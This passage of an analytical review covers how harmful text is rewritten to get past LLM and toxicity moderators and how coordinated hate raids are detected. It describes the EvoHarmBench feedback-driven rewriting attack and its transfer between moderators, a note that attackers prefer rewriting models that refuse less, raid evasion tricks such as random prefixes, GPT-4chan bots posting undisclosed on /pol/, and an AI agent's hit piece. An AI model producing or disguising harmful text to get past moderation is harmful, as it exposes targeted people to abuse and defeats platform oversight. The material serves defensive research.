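On average, the attack roughly doubled the share of texts that got past the moderators. Abuse was the hardest category, but most attempts in it still succeeded. Jian and colleagues give no single-pass figure for abuse as a whole, so the table doesn't show how much rewriting raised the success rate for abuse.

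The process needed few attempts. If every round covers the whole cluster, as the published algorithm describes, the moderator judges each text about 13 times, whereas TextFooler sent HateBench's detectors 207 to 329 queries per text. Success rose quickly in the first rounds and then levelled off. The comparison with the originals doesn't isolate the effect of adapting, because the originals weren't rewritten. A single rewrite without feedback would probably have produced some of the 42-point increase.

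Training on a platform's own data barely helped. Jian and colleagues fine-tuned three small language models on 5,000 real posts from a moderation platform, half of them harmful. The attack's success rate fell from 92.2% to 89.1% against one model but rose slightly against the other two, from 91.2% to 91.4% and from 90.6% to 92.5%. The training posts were ordinary moderation data, not rewrites produced by the attack, so the result doesn't show whether training on such rewrites would work better.

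### How far the 80.3% figure can be trusted

The original texts had all got past a platform's moderation, and a language model selected them for signs of deliberate evasion. They are therefore not a fair sample of harmful posts, and the 38.4% miss rate on them is weak evidence of how much ordinary abuse these moderators miss. In this benchmark, "abuse" includes swearing, curses and personal insults as well as discrimination, so the success rate for hate speech alone could be higher or lower than 62.5%.

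A larger doubt is whether the ratings of meaning are reliable. The same model, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, wrote the rewrites, rated them and proposed the new strategies. When rating, it had the original beside the rewrite, which makes a disguise much easier to decode than it would be for someone who comes across only the rewrite in a comment thread.

Jian and colleagues had human reviewers check 438 rewrites that had passed moderation. The reviewers found harmful meaning in 228 of the 272 rewrites the model had accepted (83.8%) and 128 of the 166 it had rejected (77.1%). The model's rating therefore hardly separated rewrites in which people could find harmful meaning from those in which they couldn't. As described, the sample should have contained at most 260 accepted rewrites, not 272.

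The evidence doesn't support the researchers' conclusion that their success rate is a conservative lower bound. They base it on the model having rejected many rewrites that people still recognised as harmful, but they deliberately sampled accepted and rejected rewrites in equal numbers, and accepted rewrites are far more common in the main results for the seven leading moderators. If 83.8% of the successes are real, the 80.3% rate falls to about 67%. Counting rejected rewrites that people would have accepted could raise it, but only to about 83% even if every remaining rewrite had passed moderation. The true rate is probably between 67% and 83%, which is still far above the miss rate for the originals.

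The choice of rewriting model made a bigger difference. With Gemini 3.1 Pro as the moderator, Jian and colleagues replaced DeepSeek in all three of its roles:

| Model that rewrites and judges | Success, all categories | Success, abuse only |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 73.0% | 48.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 39.9% | 24.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.3% | 1.2% |

Gemini missed 37.1% of the original texts, so twelve rounds with Qwen3-32B achieved little more than posting them unchanged would have. Qwen3-32B replaced both the writer and the judge, so it is unclear whether it wrote worse disguises or rated them more strictly.

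GPT-5.5's low figure has a different cause. The model refused, gave a warning or wrote an acceptable text in response to 79.5% of the requests. About 60% of the remaining requests succeeded, so GPT-5.5's safeguards protected Gemini more than any lack of skill did. An attacker would choose a model that refuses less often, as Becker and colleagues' results with Mistral-Instruct also suggest.

The attack had other advantages that a real user might lack. It received the moderator's decisions and the reasons for them, whereas a platform may tell users only that a post broke a rule. The program also chose its strategies on the same texts it used to measure success, so a strategy might do worse on new texts of the same kind.

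The rewrites kept much of their effect on moderators they had not been prepared for. Jian and colleagues took 1,000 final rewrites prepared against each of GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro and submitted them to the other two. Between 48.7% and 55.4% went undetected. GPT-5.5, for example, missed 48.7% of the rewrites prepared against Claude, compared with 31.7% of the originals. An attacker could therefore prepare texts against a substitute for the real moderator, as in HateBench.

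The headline rate depends heavily on the attacker's model and on who judges the result. These checks support a narrower claim, that a capable rewriting model with few safeguards, given detailed feedback, can get most disguised Chinese texts past leading LLM moderators.

EvoHarmBench is also closer than HateBench to how a campaign might prepare its messages, because one strategy has to work for a whole cluster of texts. The average success rate exceeded 80% in 139 of the 229 clusters. Participants in a raid could share such a strategy and each apply it to different wording. But the benchmark does not measure whether a platform would connect the resulting posts.

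### What a sound test has to state

An attack's success rate is hard to interpret without knowing what the attacker could see. DynaHate's annotators learned immediately whether each new text had fooled the detector, TextFooler receives a score for every version of a text, and EvoHarmBench's rewriting model receives the moderator's reasons. Tests that give the attacker more feedback than a platform gives its users are useful for planning a defence, but their results probably overstate what an ordinary user could do.

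The number of attempts can change the result just as much. If each rewrite has a 20% chance of passing and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten passes is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. A researcher could truthfully report either 20% or 89% for the same detector. Real attempts are not independent, since a detector that recognises one disguise will often recognise similar ones, so researchers should report the measured success rate after each attempt. The distinction matters for raids, where 500 people might each try once or a few might keep trying until they find a wording the rest can use.

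Someone also has to check that the rewritten text keeps its harmful meaning. The best judges are people who see only the rewrite, as its readers would, and don't know whether it got past the detector. For hate speech, they should also say whom the text attacks, because a rewrite can remain offensive after losing its target. If a model judges the texts, the researchers should compare its decisions with people's on a sample that reflects the mix of texts in the main results.

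EvoHarmBench does not measure false positives, so a moderator that blocked everything would get a perfect result. The ranking of the seven moderators could therefore partly reflect how readily each one blocks text in general. HateCheck avoids this problem by including harmless counterparts to its hateful texts. A test of evasion can do the same by also applying each disguise to harmless texts, as SinoGlyphBench did with its altered Chinese characters.

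Finally, researchers should report the detector's version, date and threshold. For an LLM moderator, the version includes the written instructions. When Paschalides and colleagues added a collection's own definition of hate to the instructions of several inexpensive decision models, between 2.8% and 28% of the decisions changed. Across 28 comparisons, including some with a model built to apply written policies, agreement with the labels improved significantly in eight and worsened significantly in eight. Researchers should also keep the detector's individual outputs, because a provider can update or withdraw the service, and nobody will be able to rerun HateCheck on Perspective, for example, once it closes.

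## What real hate campaigns look like to a detector

The evasion methods described so far mostly come from experiments. People who run real campaigns can use much cruder text and rely on volume rather than disguise. The best-measured example is a wave of "hate raids" on Twitch in 2021, in which automated accounts flooded streamers' chats with abuse.

### The Twitch raids of 2021

For *Hate Raids on Twitch* (2023), Han, Seering and colleagues recorded the public chat of 9,664 channels from 2 to 16 September 2021. They started with lists of suspected bots that Twitch users had compiled, then searched the chats for near-copies of those accounts' messages.

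| Measurement | Result |
|---|---|
| Messages recorded | 244.7 million |
| Raids found | 60, in 57 channels |
| Raid messages | 2,947 |
| Accounts per raid | 32 (median), 222 (highest) |
| Messages per raid | 36 (median) |
| Duration | Under 16 seconds in most raids |

The messages were openly hateful. Two researchers read all 2,947 of them and found anti-Black racism in 59 of the 60 raids, usually expressed as threats of violence. The attackers used the same text in many channels regardless of who the streamer was, and only about one in ten of the raided streamers was Black.

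Different accounts often posted the same message with different random characters at the start. In a milder, invented example, one account might post "7kq2 Varnians go home | nobody wants you here" and the next "m0x9 Varnians go home | nobody wants you here". People can still read the message, but a filter that blocks only exact duplicates would miss it. A toxicity classifier's score would probably change little, because the insult is intact. Some messages also contained look-alike letters, which interfere with a classifier more directly by altering the abusive words themselves. In one that Han and colleagues reproduce, capital i's replace the l's in "kill".

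Even if a message is easy to recognise, a human moderator may not have time to act on it. A moderator who needed three seconds to ban each of 32 accounts would take 96 seconds, but most raids ended within 16. Banning an account also prevented little, because 81% of the accounts sent only one message in a raid. Twitch had disabled nearly all of the accounts by the time the researchers looked them up, but the streamers and their viewers had already read the messages.

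Attackers can change their text far faster than developers can retrain a detector. On Twitch, two channels were raided again within 30 minutes of a first raid, and both times the attackers had switched to a different text. *Moderating New Waves of Online Hate with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), which introduced HateGuard, notes that new kinds of hate appear abruptly, while collecting and labelling training examples typically takes months.

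Han and colleagues also interviewed seven streamers who were Black, LGBTQ+ or both, and some described much longer attacks. One was raided for about three and a half hours during a single stream. Attackers published streamers' home addresses and phone numbers, and one streamer hired a lawyer after threats against their children. Some streamers left Twitch.

A toxicity classifier could miss some of the most frightening parts of these attacks. A home address contains no abuse, so it would get a low score. Attackers also put addresses in usernames and repeatedly followed the streamer, so the threat could arrive in a follow notification. A detector that scores only chat messages doesn't process those notifications.

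In another study with the main title *Hate Raids on Twitch*, Cai, Chowdhury and colleagues (2023) analysed 3,944 Reddit comments about the raids. They argue that organised attacks defeat ordinary moderation through scale and intensity. A moderator can explain the rules to one abusive viewer or ban them, but neither works against hundreds of accounts that arrive together.

Han and colleagues recorded only channels that averaged at least 100 viewers, to respect the privacy of smaller communities, although nearly 99% of Twitch streams had fewer than 50. They found raids by searching for near-copies of known bot messages, so they would almost certainly have missed a raid in which every participant wrote something different. The repetition in their data is therefore partly a result of how they searched.

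In some raids, people write their own messages. In March 2022, streamers on Cozy.tv, a site founded by a white nationalist, organised attacks on women and LGBTQ+ streamers on Twitch. The participants posted by hand, so measures against bots would probably not have stopped them.

### What a detector misses when it scores messages separately

About one in 83,000 of the messages Han and colleagues recorded was a raid message. Ordinary abuse is far more common. In *Toxicity in Twitch Chats*, Fuchs, Rupp and colleagues (2026) used a language model to label 20 million messages from popular gaming streams, and it classed 2.4% as toxic. About 18% of those, or 0.43% of all messages, involved discrimination.

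If that share also applied to the 2021 chats, they would have contained about a million discriminatory messages, more than 300 for every raid message. The comparison is rough because the two studies covered different channels and years and used different definitions. But it suggests that a moderator who reviewed hateful messages from across the platform one by one would rarely see a raid message, and would have little reason to treat it differently from the rest. A raid stands out because dozens of hateful messages reach one channel within seconds, and a score for a single message doesn't reflect that pattern.

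Shukla and colleagues tested whether surrounding messages affect what Twitch's AutoMod blocks. They sent it 100 hateful posts from the SBIC collection, and it blocked 35. When they mixed those posts with 100 harmless ones, AutoMod blocked the same 35. Changing the order of the messages made no difference either. They conclude that AutoMod does not use the context of a conversation.

The result is consistent with a filter that scores each message alone, but it isn't decisive. Harmless posts on unrelated subjects give a moderator no reason to change their mind about a hateful one, so even a filter that used context might have made the same 35 decisions. The researchers also kept within Twitch's limits on posting speed and sent the messages from one account. A test closer to a real hate campaign would send near-copies of a borderline message from dozens of accounts within a few seconds, and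 check whether AutoMod became stricter as they accumulated.

During the AutoMod audit, Twitch repeatedly banned the researchers' accounts, which they suspect was due to its anti-fraud measures. They had to create 30 developer accounts to finish. Some messages, most of them containing slurs, reached neither the chat nor AutoMod's queue, which suggests that a separate filter removes the worst language first. A raid today might therefore face an account check or a slur filter before AutoMod scores any messages, so AutoMod's recall is not a good measure of how well Twitch as a whole stops raids.

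Detectors can be given some context. Fuchs and colleagues gave their model each labelled message along with the previous ten seconds of chat, which could include much of a typical raid. But the model classified only the labelled message as toxic or not, and the study did not examine raids.

Labelling the collection was also slow. It took about 306 hours on four graphics processors, which together handled roughly 18 messages a second if all four ran throughout. The channels in the 2021 study produced about 200 messages a second on average, so labelling them live would have needed about 11 times as much hardware, and more at busy times.

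### Whether coordinated accounts score as more toxic

Three large studies of Twitter, all using Perspective, suggest that a platform would do badly if it tried to find campaigns by looking for accounts whose posts are noticeably more toxic than other people's. Most of the coordinated accounts they studied were promoting political messages rather than attacking a person or group, so the results apply only indirectly to raids.

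*The influence of coordinated behavior on toxicity* (Loru, Cinelli and colleagues, 2024) studied 11 million tweets from the month before the 2019 UK general election. The researchers classed 5,438 accounts as coordinated because these accounts were among the most active resharers and tended to reshare the same tweets. They measured how toxic each user could be at their worst by averaging the toxicity scores of the user's most toxic 10% of tweets.

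| Tweets counted | Coordinated users | Other users |
|---|---|---|
| Original tweets and reshares | 0.427 | 0.466 |
| Original tweets only | 0.519 | 0.492 |

Coordinated users were slightly less toxic than other users overall, but slightly more toxic in the tweets they wrote themselves. Those tweets were also clearly more toxic than the ones they reshared. Loru and colleagues suggest that coordinated users may avoid resharing toxic posts so that moderators don't notice them. A simpler explanation is that many of them were party supporters passing on official campaign messages, which tend to be polite. The data don't show which explanation is right.

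Neither difference would help a platform much, because the overall gap was about 0.04, while scores within each group typically varied by 0.12 to 0.17 around the average. Any threshold that caught many coordinated users would catch a similar share of other users.

In *Israel-Hamas War on X*, Elmas, Silva and colleagues (2026) analyzed each group of coordinated accounts separately. In 4.5 million tweets from late 2023, they found 11 groups, with 541 accounts in total, whose members reshared the same accounts or posted the same text unusually often. Three of the groups scored significantly higher than uncoordinated users on all six Perspective attributes tested, which include insults, threats and identity attacks. Most of the other groups did not score significantly higher on any attribute.

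The researchers also checked 191 posts that coordinated accounts had widely reshared and judged 12 of them misleading. The table shows five of the groups, with uncoordinated users for comparison.

| Accounts the group mainly reshared | Median toxicity score | Misleading posts |
|---|---|---|
| Hizb ut-Tahrir, an Islamist organisation | 0.306 | 0 |
| An Indonesian war news account | 0.286 | 1 |
| Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei | 0.248 | 6 |
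| *Uncoordinated users* | 0.237 | – |
| An Indian fact-checking organisation | 0.199 | 5 |
| The Ahmadiyya Muslim community | 0.150 | 0 |

The most toxic group reshared none of the misleading posts, while a group with below-average toxicity reshared five. A platform looking for false claims would have started with the wrong groups if it had used toxicity to decide which to investigate. Elmas and colleagues conclude that toxicity and misleading content are uncorrelated, but that is too strong. They measured a correlation of 0.32 across 11 groups, and with so few groups only a correlation of about 0.6 or more would have been statistically significant. The individual exceptions are better evidence that toxicity can't be used as a proxy for misleading content.

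Even the most toxic group had a median score of 0.306, far below the 0.7 that researchers often use to class a text as toxic. But the published effect size implies that a randomly chosen member of that group would score higher than a randomly chosen uncoordinated user about 73% of the time. A member of the Ahmadiyya group would do so about 25% of the time.

High scores in this study do not necessarily indicate hate. The Indonesian group's posts often described deaths, with phrases such as "killed in an airstrike", and Perspective may have given them high scores because they reported violent news. Perspective's accuracy also varies between languages.

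A more serious problem with applying these results to hate campaigns is that the dataset left out tweets containing racist or otherwise derogatory keywords. It would therefore have missed most tweets from a group that posted mainly slurs, and the groups it did include may have been more toxic than their scores suggest.

The largest of the three studies, *Toxicity in State Sponsored Information Operations* (Shafin and Ahmed, 2025), scored 56 million posts from 42,405 accounts that Twitter had identified between 2018 and 2021 as linked to governments. It counted posts as toxic if they scored above 0.5 on any of six attributes.

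Across the campaigns, 1.53% of posts were toxic. The share ranged from 0.25% for Armenia's operation to 5.28% for Russia's. Identity attacks, the attribute closest to hate speech, made up about 0.2% of all posts. Every account belonged to a campaign, but two thirds never posted anything toxic, so a filter using the same toxicity threshold would have flagged none of their posts. The study did not include ordinary users, so it can't show whether 1.53% is high or low for Twitter.

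These few posts may still have had an outsized effect. On average, a toxic post received about 21 likes, reposts and replies, compared with 3.5 for other posts. But in some operations, including those of Honduras and Saudi Arabia, toxic posts received less engagement than other posts.

### Campaigns that use generated text

The Twitch attackers had to reuse their text or write more of it, and the repetition exposed them. A language model removes that constraint by writing a different message for every account. A 2022 experiment showed how this might work on a real forum.

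Yannic Kilcher, an AI researcher and YouTuber, further trained the freely available language model GPT-J on several years of posts from /pol/, a 4chan message board where many users express racist and other hateful views. The resulting model, GPT-4chan, imitated the board's style. Kilcher then had bots post its output on /pol/ without telling anyone (The Gradient, 2022).

The first bot appeared to post from the Seychelles and soon attracted suspicion. It replied in discussions all over the board, far more often than a person could. The Next Web reports that the biggest clue was its many replies with no text. Human users also post empty replies, but they usually attach an image, which the bot could not do. Some users blamed government agents instead.

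Kilcher switched the bot off after 48 hours. Most users had not realised that nine other bots had been running for the previous 24 hours. Together, the bots posted about 15,000 times in that day, more than 10% of all posts on the board. After some adjustments, Kilcher ran them for another day, which brought the total to over 30,000 posts in 7,000 discussions. These figures come from Kilcher's own video.

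A toxicity classifier would have been little use for finding these bots. They imitated a board where hateful posts were already common, so a high score would not have distinguished them from the regular users. People noticed the bots' posting rate, location and empty replies.

GPT-4chan was a real deployment of generated hate, but it was not a raid, because one person, Kilcher, controlled all the bots and they did not target a particular victim. He called it a prank and said bad language was expected on /pol/. The AI safety researcher Lauren Oakden-Rayner objected that Kilcher had experimented on people without their consent (Fortune, 2022). Oakden-Rayner then received transphobic and other hateful messages, which Kilcher condemned. By the time Hugging Face disabled access to the model, people had downloaded it more than 1,400 times, and several had shared copies elsewhere.

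Good evidence of later hate campaigns written by language models is scarce, although the technology has become much better and cheaper. Several recent investigations describe automated accounts. For *Manufactured debate*, a joint investigation by European public broadcasters, Wackenreuther, Katzlinger and colleagues (2026) examined at least 17.5 million comments on the broadcasters' Instagram and Facebook accounts from April 2025 to March 2026. They found bot-driven hate speech alongside political campaigns and commercial spam. Iran attracted more coordinated inauthentic activity than any other topic.

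The Jerusalem Post's *Bot networks systematically amplify anti-Israel social media content, study says* reports that CAM, a group that campaigns against antisemitism, similarly found a bot network amplifying both anti-Israel and antisemitic content. These categories overlap but are not the same, so the size of such a network would not show how much hate speech it spread.

Neither case is good evidence about generated text, because bots can post or reshare what people have written. In November 2026, the researcher J. Nathan Matias publicly asked whether anyone was collecting examples of AI agents used for harassment. The one example that Matias (2026) linked to was a first-hand account by the target of a "hit piece" published by an AI agent. That case involved a single agent attacking one person, not a coordinated campaign against a group.

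Hate campaigns written with language models may not be rare, even though few have been documented. Investigators often find coordinated accounts because the accounts post the same text, and a campaign with varied, fluent messages would be harder to find and harder to attribute to a language model. Most detailed figures on how detectors handle machine-written hate currently come from experiments such as HateBench rather than from observed campaigns.

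### The test nobody has published

No published study appears to have run current toxicity classifiers on messages from a real raid. Han and colleagues collected suitable messages but coded them by hand. Shukla and colleagues tested the right platform but used messages from research datasets.

The closest match is an older study, *Countering hate on social media* (2020), which trained a classifier on posts by members of Reconquista Germanica, a German hate group, and of Reconquista Internet, a group that formed to oppose it. *Impact and dynamics of hate and counter speech online* (2020) describes Reconquista Germanica as a highly organised far-right "troll army", set up two months before the 2017 federal election to help the party Alternative für Deutschland. Because the members had identified themselves, the researchers could label the posts by group membership. A classifier trained this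 way learns to tell one group's posts from the other's, so its accuracy doesn't show whether a general-purpose detector would have flagged the hateful ones.

Earlier results allow only a rough guess at how many of the Twitch raid messages a classifier would have caught. Perspective flagged every direct threat in HateCheck, and most of the raids contained threats, so it would probably have caught many of the messages written in plain spelling. But the attackers combined unrelated fragments, symbols, random characters and some look-alike letters in the same message. AutoMod let through most altered spellings when tested, so recall on the real messages could be much lower.

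The recorded messages would also make an imperfect test set. Han and colleagues logged only what appeared in public chat, so messages already blocked by a filter are missing. The collection therefore probably contains too few of the easiest messages to catch, and a detector's recall on it might underestimate its recall on complete raids.

Researchers running the test would need to report results by raid as well as by message. Suppose a detector flags 80% of the messages across 60 raids of 36 messages each. It might miss about seven messages in every raid. But near-copies tend to get similar scores, so it might instead flag every message in 48 raids and none in the other 12. Recall is the same in both cases, but in the second, 12 streamers get no protection.

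## Detecting the coordination instead of the words

To find a campaign, a platform can use information that toxicity classifiers normally lack, such as which accounts posted, when they posted and what else they have shared. Researchers have tried four main ways of doing this.

| Method | What it compares | What it produces | When it can work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-duplicate matching | The wording of messages | Sets of nearly identical messages and their senders | During or after a raid |
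| Surge detection | The timing of comments and of posts in another community | Videos that may be under attack | During or after a raid |
| Target prediction | A video's title, subject and images | The chance that people will raid it | Before a raid |
| Co-sharing networks | What accounts share over weeks or months | Groups of accounts that behave unusually alike | Usually after a campaign has run for some time |

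A person or a toxicity classifier still has to judge whether the content is hateful, because people also coordinate for harmless reasons.

### Near-duplicate matching

Han and colleagues used this method to find the Twitch raids of 2021. Of the 1.32 million suspected bots on the users' lists, 516 had posted in the recorded chats. After confirming that their messages were hateful, the researchers searched the rest of the records for messages at least 95% similar. They repeated the search with the messages of each newly found account until they found nothing new, which added 1,067 accounts. They then grouped bot messages into raids, allowing at most two minutes between consecutive messages.

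The comparison relies on edit distance, the smallest number of characters that someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one message into the other. A common way to convert it into a percentage is

similarity = 1 − edit distance ÷ length of the longer message.

If an attacker adds five random characters to a 100-character message, the edit distance is 5 and the longer message has 105 characters. The similarity is 1 − 5/105, or 95.2%, so the messages match. If the attacker adds ten random characters, the similarity drops to 1 − 10/110, or 90.9%, and the messages no longer match.

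Short messages fall below the threshold after fewer character changes than long ones. "7kq2 Varnians go home | nobody wants you here" has 45 characters, and a copy that starts with "m0x9" differs in four of them. The two are only 91.1% similar, although any reader would notice the repetition. A platform could lower the threshold for short messages or ignore a random-looking first word, but looser matching also picks up more harmless repetition. Twitch viewers sometimes chant the same phrase, and in a friendly raid, a streamer sends viewers to another channel, where they post similar greetings. Text matching alone can't distinguish these from an attack.

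The method doesn't work at all on reworded messages. "Varnians should pack their bags" and "This street was nicer before they came" could belong to the same campaign, but the edit distance between them is about as large as between two unrelated sentences.

### Blocking accounts and locking the chat

Twitch users shared lists of suspected bots so that streamers could ban the accounts before they posted. One streamer told Han and colleagues about running a blocking tool all night, which banned 300,000 to 400,000 accounts at a time. But only about a third of the 1,583 raid accounts in the study were on the shared list. This share probably understates how well the lists worked, because a channel that had already banned an account would have no raid messages from it.

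Account-age checks work even if no one has reported the account. Han and colleagues found that 25% of the raid accounts had been created within two days of their first recorded message, and 3% at least several weeks before it. They probably could not determine the age of most of the others because Twitch had already disabled those accounts. A rule against very new accounts would have stopped at least a quarter of these bots, but attackers can get around it by creating accounts well in advance.

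Sery_Bot, a free tool by a developer known as Sery, combined several of these defences. In August 2021 Sery asked Twitch users for examples of raid messages and had a working bot within a couple of weeks. The bot checked new chatters against the shared lists and let a streamer lock the chat with one command. Later versions also checked account ages and scanned profile pictures for images such as swastikas. Within two months, more than 55,000 channels had installed it.

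Other developers made "panic buttons" that cleared the chat and restricted it to subscribers. Twitch released its own version, Shield Mode, in November 2022, more than a year after the raids. Since most raids ended within 16 seconds, a button that a person has to press mainly protects against the next wave. Automatic checks act sooner, but they keep out genuine newcomers. One streamer worried that people who couldn't join the chat would watch someone else.

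Volunteers joined the chat servers that attackers used to organise, and reported them, until the attackers introduced security measures in response.

### Surges in comments

People who raid by hand write different comments but tend to post them at around the same time. Hine, Onaolapo and colleagues (2016), in *Kek, Cucks, and God Emperor Trump*, used this timing to look for raids on YouTube from /pol/, the 4chan board where Kilcher later ran his bots. They could not rely on searching for calls to raid, because 4chan bans users for making them. They collected 10,809 threads that linked to 19,568 YouTube videos and compared the timing of posts in each thread with the timing of comments under the video.

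Suppose someone on a forum links to a Varnian singer's video, and users post in the thread 0, 10 and 25 minutes later. Comments appear under the video at 2, 12 and 27 minutes. Subtracting every posting time from every comment time gives nine differences. Three of them are 2 minutes and the other six all differ, so the estimated lag between thread and video is 2 minutes. Real data are messier, so the researchers smoothed the differences before finding the most common one.

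For 14% of the videos, commenting peaked while the thread was active. Lags tended to be closer to zero for videos with more hateful comments and for videos that shared many commenters with another video. The second pattern suggests that some of the same people moved from target to target.

Hine and colleagues infer that almost all the videos that received hateful comments during a thread's lifetime were probably connected with raids, but the correlation doesn't establish that. A provocative new video could attract hateful comments and start a 4chan discussion at the same time without either causing the other. The researchers do not claim they can classify any individual video as raided.

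Monitoring the source community can also reveal new coded language. On 22 September 2016, after Google announced machine-learning tools against trolling, a /pol/ thread urged users to replace slurs with the names of technology companies. That day, "google" appeared on the board at more than five times its normal rate. On Twitter the next day, the campaign's most popular hashtag appeared in only 5 of about 3 million sampled tweets. Anyone reading the board could have recorded the new code at once, when there would have been little sign of it in Twitter's own data.

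### Tracing a surge to its source

Saeed, Papadamou and colleagues (2023) built *TUBERAIDER*, a system to identify which community is behind a surge. They used three sources: /pol/, the pro-Trump Reddit forum r/The_Donald, and 16 Reddit forums about "incels", people who describe themselves as involuntarily celibate.

The system first finds the 20 most characteristic words of each of the three communities, using a weighting called TF-IDF that favours words common in one collection and rare in the others. Many of these words are not abusive, such as "news" and "vote" in the list for r/The_Donald. The system then looks for days when a video's comment count exceeded its daily average by more than one standard deviation. Finally, a classifier uses the 60 words to assign the comments from those days to one of the communities or to none.

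The system chose correctly for 75.3% of 200 test videos. A choice counted as correct if the system named the community where someone had posted a link to the video, or recognised that the video came from none of the three. Nobody had confirmed that the linked videos were raided, and people also link to music videos because they like them. The figure therefore measures how well the system recognises a community's language rather than how well it recognises a raid.

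A larger trial shows the same problem. The system discarded 8,644 of 9,999 linked videos because they had no peak that reached its minimum of 90 comments. It identified the linking community for 700 of the remaining 1,355, or 52%. The other 655 could be mistakes or videos that nobody attacked.

The minimum could also exclude small raids, since half of the Twitch raids had 36 messages or fewer. Saeed and colleagues had two people check 99 of the less-discussed videos, who found at most two possible attacks. Without a minimum, the system would have too many peaks to examine. Videos with any peaks had 17.5 on average, so a peak by itself is weak evidence of an attack.

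Toxicity scores would not have separated the videos well either. Comments on the 700 videos averaged a Perspective score of 0.246, compared with 0.218 for those on videos that had large peaks but that the system did not attribute. Saeed and colleagues recommend using the system to flag possible attacks for a person to assess.

### Predicting which videos people will raid

By the time a surge is visible, the target has usually seen some of the comments. In *You Know What to Do*, Mariconti, Suarez-Tangil and colleagues (2018) tried to predict raids as soon as a user uploads a video. The title is a phrase that 4chan users sometimes post beside a link to a target.

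The researchers took their examples from Hine and colleagues' data. They counted a video as raided if the lag between the 4chan thread and the video's comments was under a day and the video received more than one comment with a hate word per 10,000 seconds (roughly nine a day). They found 428 such videos and also examined them by hand. They compared these with 789 videos that 4chan users had linked to but apparently not raided, and with 14,444 other YouTube videos from similar categories.

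Three models each estimated the chance that a video would be raided. One used the title, description, tags and other details that the uploader enters, another used a transcript of the speech, and the third used an automatic description of the preview image. A fourth model combined their estimates. The table includes the combined model's AUC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen raided video above a randomly chosen unraided one.

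| Test | Raided videos | Other videos | Recall | Precision | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raided against all others | 85 | 14,890 | 88% | 3% | 0.94 |
| Raided against others linked on 4chan | 85 | 446 | 69% | 34% | 0.80 |

Despite an AUC of 0.94, the system had a precision of 3%, so it flagged about 30 other videos for each raided one. Mariconti and colleagues estimate that a platform would have to take action on 16% of all videos. Raids are probably much rarer on YouTube than in this test, which would make precision lower still.

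The second test is harder because all its videos had interested 4chan users. The drop from 0.94 to 0.80 suggests that the system's success in the first test came largely from recognising subjects that 4chan users discuss. Words such as "police" and "black" were typical of the raided videos, and the details that uploaders entered accounted for 98% of the combined model's decision in the first test. All the raids date from the summer of 2016, so a platform would have to retrain the system as the raiders' interests changed.

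The researchers defined raids by hateful comments, which they identified with a word list, so a raid that relied on insinuation would not have counted. A system trained on these examples may therefore not recognise the likely targets of implied hate.

Attackers on Twitch may have chosen some targets by the tags that streamers give their own channels. Han and colleagues found an LGBTQIA+ tag on 13.5% of raided streams but only 2.4% of others, and a Black or African American tag on 9.6% of raided streams but only 0.2% of others. Only 57 channels were raided, so these figures are rough, but they suggest that tags could help a platform predict raids.

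The platform's response to a prediction matters more here than for most detectors, because the flagged video or channel belongs to the potential victim. Mariconti and colleagues suggest warning the uploader, holding comments for approval, limiting how fast people can post, or temporarily turning comments off. A warning does little harm if the prediction is wrong, but turning comments off would penalise people for discussing racism or saying who they are.

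### Networks of accounts that share the same things

The fourth method looks for accounts whose behaviour is too similar to be independent. Pacheco, Hui and colleagues (2020) describe a general version in *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media*. The investigator first decides what kind of shared behaviour would be suspicious, such as resharing the same posts, and records which accounts did it. A program then calculates how similar each pair of accounts is, links the most similar pairs, and reports the groups the links form.

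Suppose the investigator has data on 1,000 accounts and wants to know whether accounts A and B are working together. Both have reshared a national newspaper and two small anti-Varnian pages. Half of all accounts reshare the newspaper, so the fact that A and B both do is weak evidence that they are. Only 10 accounts reshare each small page. A simple TF-IDF weight is the base-10 logarithm of the total number of accounts divided by the number that reshare the item. That gives log(1,000/500) ≈ 0.3 for the newspaper and log(1,000/10) = 2 for each page.

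| Item | Weight | Times A reshared it | Times B reshared it | A, weighted | B, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newspaper | 0.3 | 4 | 1 | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| First anti-Varnian page | 2 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| Second anti-Varnian page | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 |

The last two columns are the accounts' vectors, meaning lists of numbers that describe what each one shares. Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. The program multiplies the numbers row by row, adds the results, and divides by the product of the vectors' lengths:

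(1.2 × 0.3 + 6 × 4 + 4 × 6) ÷ (√53.44 × √52.09) = 48.36 ÷ 52.76 ≈ 0.92.

The highest possible value is 1, so A and B are very similar. Account C reshared the newspaper six times and a little-known gardening page once, and its similarity to A is only 0.11. Without the weights, the similarity would have been 0.79 for A and B and 0.73 for A and C, so the newspaper's popularity would have made the two pairs look almost equally similar.

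Elmas and colleagues used this method to find their 11 groups in tweets about the Israel-Hamas war. They built a network for each of five kinds of item that accounts could have in common: reshared accounts, hashtags, links, words and images. They kept only one in every 100,000 connections between accounts, merged the five networks, and ignored groups of fewer than six accounts.

Researchers have to judge where to set the cut-off for link strength. In a case study of accounts that reshared the same posts about the Syrian civil war, Pacheco and colleagues kept one link in 200. A strict cut-off gives fewer false accusations but misses looser campaigns. Keeping a fixed percentage always leaves some links, even if nobody is coordinating. Pacheco and colleagues suggest checking for this by shuffling the data and measuring how often equally strong links appear by chance.

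Elmas and colleagues excluded accounts that shared fewer than five different items, because that is too little data to establish a pattern. This version of the method would therefore have missed the many Twitch raid accounts that posted only once. Co-sharing networks are better suited to campaigns that use the same accounts for weeks.

When accounts have posted little, investigators can compare other traces, such as creation dates, profile pictures or names. Pacheco and colleagues compared usernames, without analysing any posts, to find Twitter accounts that had used the same one at different times. One username had made the news in 2015 for an offensive tweet about President Obama. Twenty-three different accounts used it within five days in March 2017, possibly to keep the persona active after reports of abuse.

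### Coordination is not always abuse

A program that searches only for bots would miss many coordinated accounts. Pacheco and colleagues ran a bot detector on the coordinated accounts from three of their case studies, and in two of the three, most accounts looked human. But a search that includes human accounts also picks up legitimate campaigns. The largest group they found on one day of the 2018 US midterm campaign was 404 accounts that had let an app post messages in favour of stricter gun laws.

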